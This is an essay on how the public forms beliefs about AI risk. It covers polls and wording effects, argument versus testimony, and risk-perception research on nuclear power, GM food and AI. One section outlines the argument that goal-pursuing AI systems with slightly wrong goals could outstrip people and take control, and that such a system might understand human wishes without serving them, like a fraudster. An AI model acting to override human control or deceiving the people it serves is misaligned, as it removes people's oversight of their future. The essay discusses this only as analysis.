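# How the Public Forms Views on AI Risk, and Whether Explicit Argument Matters

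## What it means for a belief about AI to rest on an argument

Public perception of artificial intelligence (AI) risk is what people outside the field believe and feel about the harm that AI could do. Researchers study it mostly through opinion polls and survey experiments, in which they randomly give people different texts or questions and compare the answers. Most of the attention goes to two beliefs, that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates and that it could end the human race, which researchers call extinction risk.

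Many Americans held both beliefs well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls kept by a group that researches the future of AI, lists a 2017 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. In a Morning Consult poll from the same year, 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. The beliefs have lasted. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 1,800 Americans rated four statements about AI: that it will cause widespread unemployment, that people risk losing control over their lives, that military AI could escalate conflicts, and that unchecked development could threaten humanity's existence. Average agreement was 5.15 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with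 the rest, which suggests a general attitude to AI more than four separate conclusions. (All four statements point the same way, though, so a habit of agreeing with whatever a survey proposes would produce the same pattern.)

Far fewer people know the theory behind these beliefs than hold the beliefs. The theory appears in economics papers, philosophy books and long blog posts that few respondents can have read. Either people reached the conclusions in some other way, or the polls are measuring something less definite than a conclusion.

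### One claim, put five ways

An explicit argument is a claim together with the premises meant to support it, so that a listener can check each step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines argument in similar terms and adds that the support can be stronger or weaker. In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, whatever other facts emerge. In arguments about the future of AI, the premises usually only make the conclusion more likely, and a new fact may make it less likely again.

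Most claims reach people in some other form. Take the claim that AI will leave many people short of work for good.

| Form | What the listener gets | What the listener can check |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "AI will leave many people short of work for good." | Nothing beyond the claim itself |
| Testimony | "A labour economist I know says it will." | Whether the economist is competent and honest |
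| Story | A film about a town where machines replace the clerks and drivers, and nobody hires them again | Whether the events seem believable |
| Personal experience | A translator loses her clients to software | That it happened to her, but not how common or lasting it is |
| Explicit argument | AI does tasks more cheaply, employers switch, new tasks go to AI as well, so demand for human work falls | Each premise, and whether the conclusion follows |

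Real conversations mix these forms. The economist may supply premises, and the listener will probably take some of them on trust, since hardly anyone can check the price of computing power alone. As a rough test, a belief rests on an argument to the extent that its holder would hold it less strongly after learning that a premise was false. The translator would still believe in job loss if someone refuted a premise about computing costs, so her belief doesn't rest on that premise.

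A belief can also be reasonable without resting on an argument. Philosophers disagree over what a hearer needs in order to accept testimony, which means believing a claim on someone's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists, following David Hume, hold that the hearer needs independent reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have grounds for doubt. Critics say that the reductionist rule would stop small children from learning anything from their parents, and that the non-reductionist rule would allow believing an anonymous blogger. Neither rule requires the hearer to reconstruct the speaker's reasoning, but under both, a second expert who flatly contradicts the first can give the hearer grounds for doubt.

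### An argument for lasting job loss

The argument in the last row of the table looks like this when written out:

1. AI comes to do more and more tasks at a lower cost than people.
2. Employers give each task to whoever does it at the lowest cost.
3. When new kinds of work appear, AI does those at a lower cost too.
4. So demand for human labour falls and does not recover.

The conclusion that the loss will last depends on the third premise. Machines have taken over human tasks for centuries, and people have moved on to other tasks. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted in 2026, the economist Noah Smith notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and that nobody worked in "digital media marketing" in 1950. Someone who accepts the first two premises but rejects the third should expect upheaval followed by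 new work.

Smith's main reply disputes the first premise, and he means it to hold even if AI becomes better than people at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, which concerns what someone does best relative to the other things they could be doing. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. Smith argues that AI is in the same position as long as computing power is limited. Suppose a certain amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value by handling a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor would produce $200 by handling the appointment. Using the AI for the appointment gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. "Lower cost" in the first premise has to include the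 forgone $2,000, which makes the human doctor cheaper than the AI.

Whether this is reassuring depends on which resources are scarce. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because keeping them took up city land and human time that had become more valuable for other uses. Smith accepts that competition for energy could harm people in a similar way. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, other people could not afford fuel or food. He expects governments to intervene before then, and he suspects that the difficulty of making chips will limit AI before energy does. He still recommends, in his 2026 preface, some limit on the land and energy that data centres may use.

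A second weakness is that although everyone has a comparative advantage in something, the theory sets no minimum on what that work pays. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep only a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages, and that this would be consistent with the theory.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, formally models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. Some tasks may stay with people, but wages settle at the value of the computing needed to replace them. Total output becomes the sum of one part proportional to computing power and another proportional to labour. To illustrate with invented numbers, if labour and computing each contribute 50 units, workers receive half of output. If computing's contribution then grows to 4,950 units, the same workers still produce and earn 50,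 which is now 1% of the total. Labour's share of the economy therefore heads towards zero even if nobody is out of work. Fortune (2026) stressed in its account of the paper that people can keep their jobs without sharing in growth.

"AI will take our jobs" can mean at least three things: people will have no work, their work will be badly paid, or they will have steady work but a vanishing share of the wealth. A poll question about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs covers only the first.

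### An argument for losing control

The best-known argument for extinction risk also has three premises:

1. Developers build AI systems that pursue goals, planning and acting over many steps to reach them.
2. The goals that these systems end up with are not quite the goals people wanted them to have.
3. The systems become more capable than people at most of the things that bring power, such as research, planning and persuasion.
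4. So where the systems' goals conflict with human ones, the systems' goals win, and people lose control of their future.

Getting from there to extinction requires the further premise that pursuing the systems' goals would make human survival impossible, for instance by using up resources that people need to live. Someone could accept the first four lines of the argument and still expect humanity to survive in a reduced position, much as many animals do now.

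A standard objection to the second premise is that it had more force when nobody knew how to get a machine to understand ordinary language. Current models learn from an enormous body of human writing, and developers then train them to act as helpful assistants, so critics say they already have a detailed grasp of what people want. Defenders answer that a system can grasp what people want without aiming at it, as a good fraudster does with his victims. The two sides disagree about whether training instils the aims themselves or only skill at describing and imitating them, and about whether a small mismatch in aims stays small once a system is far more capable than the people checking it.

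### The claim that the public needs no argument

People who worry about AI disagree over how much of this the public has to hear. One position is that public understanding can do without it. Its premises are these:

1. Most people already believe that AI threatens jobs and may threaten humanity.
2. They came to believe it without working through an argument.
3. The central ideas are simple, and sound like common sense once someone states them plainly.
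4. Trust, a speaker's manner and strong feeling do more than premises to make people take a danger seriously.
5. So public understanding of AI risk does not need explicit argument.

The third and fourth premises have support among people who try to warn others about AI risk. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes the key concerns as straightforward, sensible and widely supported. It warns that listeners read social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the worry invites them to dismiss it. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* argues that logical arguments about AI far more capable than people leave the emotions untouched. It compares them to an odourless gas, which people don't avoid until someone adds a smell. These are impressions from conversation, and measuring the size of such effects takes experiments.

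The gas comparison also shows a gap in the reasoning. The first four premises are about believing something and taking it seriously, but the conclusion is about understanding it, which may require more. A bad smell gets people out of the house, but they can't tell from the smell alone which pipe is leaking, or whether the smell comes from the drains.

An argument could be necessary for persuading people, improving what they believe, or settling what to do, and it may be necessary for some of these but not others. These purposes roughly match the functions of arguing that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes.

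The first is getting people to accept a claim. The 2017 polls suggest that many Americans accepted both claims about AI without an argument, so not everyone needs one. An argument might still persuade some of the others. Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Laboratory studies and online debating forums show that reasons sometimes change minds, but research on political and religious convictions finds that people often reject arguments that threaten their identity. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts tested whether arguments about AI change people's minds.

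Knowing the argument for a belief changes how a person can respond when the belief is challenged. Suppose a man believes AI will cause lasting job loss because his brother-in-law does, and a colleague tells him that people said the same about the power loom. He can do little more than choose which of them to trust. Someone who knows the argument can see that the colleague is disputing its third premise, and can ask whether anything about AI makes the next round of new tasks different. That can make the belief easier to defend, or easier to give up if it doesn't hold up. John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill thought that beliefs that survive such challenges are better grounded than they were before.

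The third use of an argument is to work out which policies follow from it. Two voters may both say that AI will take jobs, but their reasons may support quite different policies. Retraining makes sense if people will do the new tasks, but very little if AI will do those too. Smith's reasoning supports limits on the energy and land that data centres use. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income ends up going to computing power, so it matters who owns it.

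### Belief, concern and salience

The claim that most people "already believe" in AI risk rests on polls, which measure several things that are easily confused. A belief is something a person thinks is true or likely. Concern, in survey research, means telling a pollster that one is worried about something. Salience is how much of a person's attention an issue gets compared with other issues.

In early April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that respondents could have understood the question in at least three ways, as asking how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. In its own poll later that month, it asked about likelihood and worry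 separately. An estimated 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Seventy-two per cent said they worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the harm AI might do. When people had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 polls from that year, reported high concern and strong support for caution but low salience, with fewer than 1% of people naming AI as the country's most important problem. Salience can matter more to campaigners than belief does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) expresses doubt that direct talk of extinction will mobilise the public, and proposes everyday harms as a better way to raise AI's political salience.

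### Answers made up on the spot

Some people in these polls had probably never considered the question before they heard it. Zaller and Feldman argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that this is normal in public opinion. They looked at interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions about relations with Russia and government services in January and June 1980. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

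An older explanation, from the political scientist Philip Converse, was that many people have no real attitude and politely choose an option almost at random. Other scholars replied that attitudes are stable and survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman proposed that people hold a mix of considerations, or reasons for leaning one way or the other, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. The questionnaire itself can bring them to mind. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia.

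At the extreme, people give opinions on things that do not exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law they had invented. According to HuffPost's *Beware* (2013), 20% to 40% of people in a series of such surveys offered a view on fictitious or otherwise unknown legislation. In one experiment the share fell from 24% to 4% when interviewers let people say they had not thought much about the issue. HuffPost and YouGov repeated the exercise in 2013 and told some respondents that President Obama wanted the act repealed. Among those respondents, 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. They had only a name to go on, which is about the weakest form of testimony. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study, found that such answers are more common among people who call themselves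 interested in politics, and less common among those who know more about it.

The comparison is imperfect because AI is real and most people have heard something about it. Zaller and Feldman's account fits better. A respondent asked about AI and extinction for the first time might think of a film, a headline or a chatbot that helped with a letter, and "somewhat concerned" is a fair summary of that mixture. On another day, the same respondent might think of different things.

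### What changed when the questions changed

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked or answered, without any difference in belief. American polls from 2023 contain several likely examples. Their figures are now out of date, but the pattern still matters for interpreting newer polls.

The AI Impacts review highlighted two estimates of extinction risk. In March 2023, the polling firm Public First asked how likely it was that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%. The later question covered a shorter period, so its answers should have been slightly lower. One clear difference was that Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest, while Rethink Priorities had people give their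 own percentage. Answers to the Rethink Priorities question varied widely. The mean was 26%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have said exactly zero.

This was not a controlled experiment, because the samples differed and Rethink Priorities showed its respondents a statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that called extinction risk a global priority. AI Impacts concluded that true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must lie well below 15%, because people rated several other dangers as bigger. That inference depends on respondents giving consistent probabilities from one question to the next, which may not be true here.

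Broader judgements also differed between polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities had given respondents a finer scale of answers, and it noted that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", a phrase that may bring hostile robots to mind.

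YouGov, by contrast, found the same level of concern after changing its poll. Critics complained that the first version had primed people by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the question on extinction. Within days, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens that moved the alarming question to the end, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI among nine possible causes. Concern was again 46%, and AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. YouGov also randomly assigned three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with only the supporters' case and 60% with both sides. The supporters' version had drawn 69% in the first poll, so its support differed by 8 points between the polls, compared with at most 4 points among the three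 wordings in the second.

Before the second poll named any cause, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Slightly more then said they were concerned about AI causing it, although anyone who fears extinction by AI must logically fear extinction. Naming a cause seems to bring the danger to mind. Concern about AI otherwise held steady while estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed fifteenfold, most likely because saying you are concerned is much easier than estimating a probability. One alarming headline is enough to make a person "somewhat concerned", but it doesn't help them choose between 1% and 15%.

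## Nuclear power: how dread shapes judgements of risk

Psychologists studied how people judge a danger without statistics. Nuclear power became their main case because many Americans in the 1970s feared it far more than risk specialists did.

The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969 that economic data could show how much risk a society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, psychologists in Oregon, instead asked people directly. For a study published in 1978, they gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, swimming and food preservatives. The members judged how risky and how beneficial each one was, and how much risk would be acceptable. They thought most current risks were too high, but would tolerate more risk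 from things that brought larger benefits.

### Nine questions about thirty hazards

Researchers call the method that grew out of this study the psychometric paradigm. It has four steps:

1. People order the hazards from least to most risky. They give the least risky a score of 10 and score the others in proportion, so that 200 means twenty times as risky.
2. They rate every hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether those at risk chose to face it.
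3. The researchers average the ratings across the group, which gives each hazard a profile of nine numbers.
4. Using a technique called factor analysis, the researchers look for characteristics that rise and fall together from hazard to hazard, and combine them into a few underlying factors.

Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale, according to *Rating the Risks*, the Oregon group's 1979 account of its work with several sets of raters.

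| Characteristic | What the rater judges | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Whether people choose to face the risk | Involuntary |
| Delay | Whether the harm comes at once or later | Delayed |
| Public knowledge | Whether the people exposed understand the risk | Unknown |
| Scientific knowledge | Whether science understands the risk | Unknown |
| Control | Whether the people exposed can avoid harm by their own skill or care | Uncontrollable |
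| Newness | Whether the risk is old and familiar | Unfamiliar |
| Catastrophe | Whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers | Catastrophic |
| Dread | Whether people can think about it calmly | Dreaded |
| Severity | Whether a mishap is likely to kill | Fatal |

The nine characteristics reduced to two factors, which Slovic called dread risk and unknown risk in a 1987 article in *Science*. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. It scores high on unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, if it seems new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood.

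A hazard can be high on one factor and low on the other. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, describes a larger study by Slovic's group that covered about 90 hazards. Respondents thought the risks of microwave ovens were delayed and not well known, but voluntary and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They saw dynamite as deadly but fairly controllable. Nuclear power was high on both factors, while cars, which kill far more people, raised few of these concerns.

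By overall risk score, League members and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items. Members of the Active Club, a group of business and professional people, ranked it eighth, and a panel of 15 specialists in risk assessment ranked it 20th. But the specialists thought X-rays were riskier than the lay groups did. Both technologies expose people to radiation, so radiation alone can't explain the fear of nuclear power.

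The specialists seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths, and their scores closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. Lay people's scores followed annual deaths only moderately. To find out what else mattered, the psychologists asked people how many more deaths they would expect in a disastrous year than in an average one. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than 25% implied at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer, and that the odds against it in any year were about two million to one.

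The possibility of disaster explained much of the fear of nuclear power, but few of the other 29 items could cause one. League members' and students' ratings of dread and lethality, combined with their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted their average risk scores almost perfectly across all 30 items. None of the nine characteristics was related to the specialists' scores.

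### How a feeling settles two questions at once

Slovic and others went on to ask whether feelings such as dread come before judgements of risk. They proposed the affect heuristic, in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits from how good or bad it feels. In practice, very risky things tend to bring large benefits, because society seldom permits things that are both dangerous and useless. The 1978 study had found little systematic relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but later work found that people often see riskier things as less beneficial, and tend to call things they like both safe and useful. This pattern was the clue that feelings might shape both judgements.

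A less emotional explanation was that people might subtract the benefits when asked about risk, and subtract the risks when asked about benefits. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reported two experiments designed to tell the explanations apart.

The first experiment put people under time pressure. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items on a computer. About half could take as long as they liked. The rest saw a clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. Risk and benefit ratings were more strongly opposed under time pressure, whereas hurrying should have weakened the opposition if it came from carefully weighing one against the other. The correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings, where −1 would mean perfect opposition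 and 0 no relation, averaged −0.45 with the clock and −0.33 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider when students were compared with one another on each item, where the correlation averaged −0.37 with the clock and −0.12 without it.

In the second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student got one of four kinds of text, which presented the risk as high, the risk as low, the benefit as high or the benefit as low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record, federal regulators at every plant, and an accident at Three Mile Island that had harmed nobody's health. It didn't mention benefits. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their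 average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Information about safety gives no direct reason to think that a power station is more useful. So by the rough test in the first section, the students' new belief about benefits did not rest on an argument about benefits. A few students may have inferred the benefits, for example by assuming that a government would only regulate something worthwhile, but the affect heuristic explains the pattern more simply.

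The effect had many exceptions. Across all three technologies, the texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only half of the attempts. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Even the name of a technology can evoke a feeling. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people given the same calculated risks supported nuclear power more when they did not know which technology the numbers described.

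### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, wrote that nobody was likely to die from the radioactivity it released, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much. The accident devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation, reduced reactor operation worldwide and hardened public opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

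Ratings of dread can help explain why people feared reactors, but not how an accident in one state affected the nuclear industry worldwide. Kasperson and colleagues proposed that information about a danger passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, public agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some signals and weakens others before passing them on. People then respond by protesting, selling their houses or demanding new rules, and others react to those responses. Kasperson and colleagues compared this spread of consequences to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

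They named four features of information that could make a danger seem greater: how much information there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it evokes. The news during the Three Mile Island accident was dramatic, as the public heard that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days and blow the top off. Nuclear energy in general evoked the symbol of the mushroom cloud.

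People also react to what they think an accident reveals. A train crash may kill many people without causing much alarm outside their families, because everyone knows roughly how trains go wrong. A small accident in a system that few people understand suggests that its managers may not understand it either, and that worse could follow. Seen this way, some of the reaction to Three Mile Island was a sensible response to evidence, because people who had heard that such accidents were extremely unlikely had just watched one happen.

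The same process can also make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt and indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas. All three were serious and well documented, but the public took relatively little interest in them.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described studies in which students and League members estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They thought murder killed about as many people as strokes, which killed about 11 times as many. The researchers attributed such mistakes to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had similar biases. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases.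 People's estimates had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the papers, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for the true figures. Newspapers may have shaped these beliefs, or editors may have chosen stories that readers already cared about.

Availability makes it harder to calm people with an argument, because explaining why a disaster is unlikely requires describing it, and listeners may remember the description longer than the reasons. Slovic and colleagues gave the example of biologists who raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, and soon regretted it. The public first praised them as responsible, but the debate then turned to increasingly frightening scenarios, and the scientists came under attack. Kasperson and colleagues added that a long explanation of how someone reached a conclusion can distract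 from whether the starting assumptions are true. They offered this as part of a framework that still needed testing. The framework describes public reactions afterwards better than it predicts which accidents will cause them.

Fear also did little to help people decide what to do. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that shutting down and starting up are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor, as take-off and landing are for an aircraft. A person could be right to fear reactors and still support a measure that made them more dangerous, unless they had some understanding of how accidents happen.

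### Was the public wrong?

The gap between public and expert scores looks like a mistake by the public only if annual deaths are the right measure of risk. Technical assessments usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. A hazard that kills one person every year counts the same as one with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once. Someone who would pay more to avoid losing a whole town cares about something this calculation leaves out and has made no arithmetic mistake.

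Consent is another such value. A motorcyclist chooses to ride, but a family may have had no say over the reactor built near their home. A review of research on rare disasters, *High impact low probability events*, calls it "not entirely accurate" to describe lay judgements as irrational, because lay people also consider catastrophe, control and threats to future generations. These could all be premises in a reasonable argument for caution, such as "An accident could kill thousands, the people nearby never agreed to the risk, and nobody fully understands the system." The League members may have been responding to the same considerations without ever putting them into words.

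This defence covers values but not beliefs about facts. Whether a reactor accident could kill 100,000 people is a question for physics and medicine, and people who expected that many deaths may have been wrong. The affect heuristic is also hard to defend as a value, because caring about catastrophe is no reason to change one's mind about how useful electricity is.

The experts could also be wrong about facts. The Reactor Safety Study used fault trees, diagrams that trace how parts of a system could fail and combine into an accident. A fault tree is a kind of explicit argument in which each branch can be checked, but a missing branch is much harder to notice. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues described, people looked at a fault tree showing why a car might fail to start, and estimated how often each cause was responsible. For one group, the researchers removed branches that accounted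 for a large share of failures. That group should have raised its estimate for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled the figure. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. An official review later concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had understated the uncertainty in its results, by an amount the reviewers could not specify.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made a separate, statistical criticism, arguing that the psychometric paradigm seems to explain so much because it works with group averages. One person's quirks cancel out another's, so averages form a much neater pattern than individual judgements do. The time-pressure experiment by Finucane and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. Among the hurried students, the correlation between the average risk and average benefit of each item was −0.69, leaving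 out two extreme items. When the researchers calculated it separately for each student, it averaged −0.45 and ranged from −0.95 to +0.28. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here falls from about 48% to about 20%.

The near-perfect prediction of lay risk scores from dread and lethality also used averages. It helps to explain why a group ranks nuclear power as riskier than power mowers. It is much less useful for explaining why one person fears the local reactor and their neighbour doesn't, which is the kind of difference that matters in opinion polls. Dread is also very close in meaning to perceived risk, which it is supposed to explain, since saying that a hazard fills you with dread is almost the same as saying that you find it risky.

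*Public health crisis as a stress test* found that, in surveys of Americans about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, the nine ratings did not always group into the two factors of dread and unfamiliarity. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff tested the approach on 1,004 sources of risk, including nuclear energy and AI. Adding information about how people use and associate the words for each risk improved its predictions, which suggests that the standard scales miss part of what makes something seem dangerous.

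### AI on the same scales

AI has some similarities to nuclear power as the public saw it in the 1970s. It is new, few people understand how it works, and most had no say in its arrival. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the comparison with 300 Italian workers in April 2025. By design, about half of them (156) worked in information technology. The workers considered seven digital hazards: generative AI, malware, phishing, identity theft, theft of passwords and other credentials, sharing information on social media, and ordinary internet browsing. They gave each an overall risk score from 1 to 7, then rated it on nine scales much like the original ones, five for dread and four for unfamiliarity.

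Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, as nuclear power had. Most of the others, including malware and phishing, were high on dread but familiar. Yet generative AI and internet browsing received the lowest overall risk scores of the seven hazards, while credential theft, identity theft and malware scored close to the maximum. Based on the Oregon findings, one would expect AI's overall score to be high as well.

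One reason is that AI stood out mainly for its unfamiliarity, and finding a hazard unfamiliar was only weakly linked to rating it as risky, and sometimes not at all. People who dreaded a hazard more did rate it as riskier, for all seven hazards, but dread was moderate for every hazard, even those in the "high" half of the map. Another possible reason, which the study did not test, is the affect heuristic. People who find a chatbot useful may judge it to be safe.

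The questionnaire's wording also matters. It defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video, gave ChatGPT as an example, and did not ask about mass unemployment or human extinction. The lay groups in Oregon rated X-rays and nuclear power very differently, although both involve radiation. People may likewise distinguish a chatbot from a machine beyond human control. If so, someone could tell a researcher that AI is among the milder online risks and tell a pollster that it threatens humanity, without contradicting themselves.

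The workers also differed from one another in ways the averages don't show. Carbone and colleagues sorted them into four groups, including one that saw digital threats as manageable and another that saw them as both severe and poorly understood. But the groups overlapped, averaging only 0.10 on a standard measure of separation that has a maximum of 1. All four found AI the least familiar and most uncertain of the hazards.

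Two studies from 2026 take up the approach without using the original scales. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* groups American adults by their answers to a national Pew Research Center survey about AI's risks and benefits, then compares the groups' views on road safety. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* examines how subjective a task is and how much harm would follow from an AI mistake. Neither study measures where AI falls on dread and unfamiliarity, so the Italian result still needs repeating with a broader sample and a list that includes AI's larger dangers.

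All these studies record what people think of AI at one moment, after their views have formed. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers research on AI built for specific tasks, found that familiarity, trust and privacy influence how risky people think it is. It also found a lack of systematic research on how those perceptions form.

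## Genetically modified food and nanotechnology: what more information does

Scientists and governments have often assumed that people oppose a new technology because they do not understand it, a view researchers call the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes it as the view that public resistance comes from ignorance, superstition and fear, and that people who understood the science would agree with the experts. If this is right, correcting people's false beliefs about a technology should reduce their opposition to it.

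Genetically modified (GM) food, from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered, is a good test because experts and the public disagree so much about it. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) cites a Pew survey in which 88% of members of a large American scientific society thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This gap was larger than for any other issue in the survey, including evolution and climate change. The public also knew little about the subject. Americans averaged 61% on a quiz of four true-or-false questions about biotechnology, where guessing would average 50%.

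### Do people who know more approve more?

Allum and colleagues pooled 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, conducted between 1989 and 2004. Each survey included a short quiz on either general science (for example, whether lasers work by focusing sound waves) or biology (for example, whether GM tomatoes contain genes while ordinary ones do not). The researchers estimated how well quiz scores predicted favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education, then averaged 499 of these estimates.

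The average was 0.08, so people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz were 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. On a seven-point scale where most people fall within 1.25 points of the average, that is a tenth of a point.

The link depended on what people knew and what they were judging. General knowledge predicted attitudes to science as a whole a little better, at 0.14, and attitudes to nuclear power about as well. It hardly predicted attitudes to GM food (about 0.03), which knowledge of biology predicted somewhat better (about 0.07). Someone who thinks that only GM tomatoes have genes may well see those genes as a foreign substance in their food, and knowing about an unrelated topic such as lasers won't correct that belief.

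In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that people who knew more about science had more positive attitudes to it in all but one of 144 countries. But neither this analysis nor the one by Allum and colleagues can show whether learning changes attitudes. People who already like science may read more about it, or a curious temperament may lead people both to read about science and to like it. Allum and colleagues deliberately offered no causal explanation.

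A small average effect can also hide large effects that cancel out. Allum and colleagues mention an earlier British study in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be either strongly for or strongly against it. Knowledge may make people surer of their opinions without moving everyone's opinion in the same direction.

### Strong opponents who feel well informed

How much people think they know can matter as much as how much they actually know. In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues, including Scott, Inbar and Rozin, published a survey of 501 American adults. Respondents rated their opposition to GM food and their concern about it from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Respondents then rated how well they understood GM food and answered 15 true-or-false science questions, five of them on genetics. Each answer gained or lost up to 3 points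 depending on the respondent's confidence, so totals could run from −45 to 45.

For every extra point of opposition, the average quiz score fell by 1.35 and people's average rating of their own understanding rose by 0.26. From the least to the most opposed, quiz scores fell by about 8 points and self-rated understanding rose by about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. Among the most extreme opponents, those who knew less tended to rate their own understanding higher.

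The link between opposition and knowledge is weak. The figures imply a correlation of about −0.2, so the two share only about 4% of their variation, and many strong opponents must know a good deal. People with almost no opposition also rated their understanding fairly highly. In a second study, opponents in the United States, France and Germany felt better informed the more strongly they objected, but their actual knowledge was clearly lower with stronger opposition only in the American sample.

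The survey also doesn't establish the direction of causation. Strong feelings might make people believe they understand a subject, or a false sense of understanding might let them leave strong feelings unexamined. Either way, the deficit model has a practical problem, because people who think they already understand GM food have little reason to read a leaflet about it.

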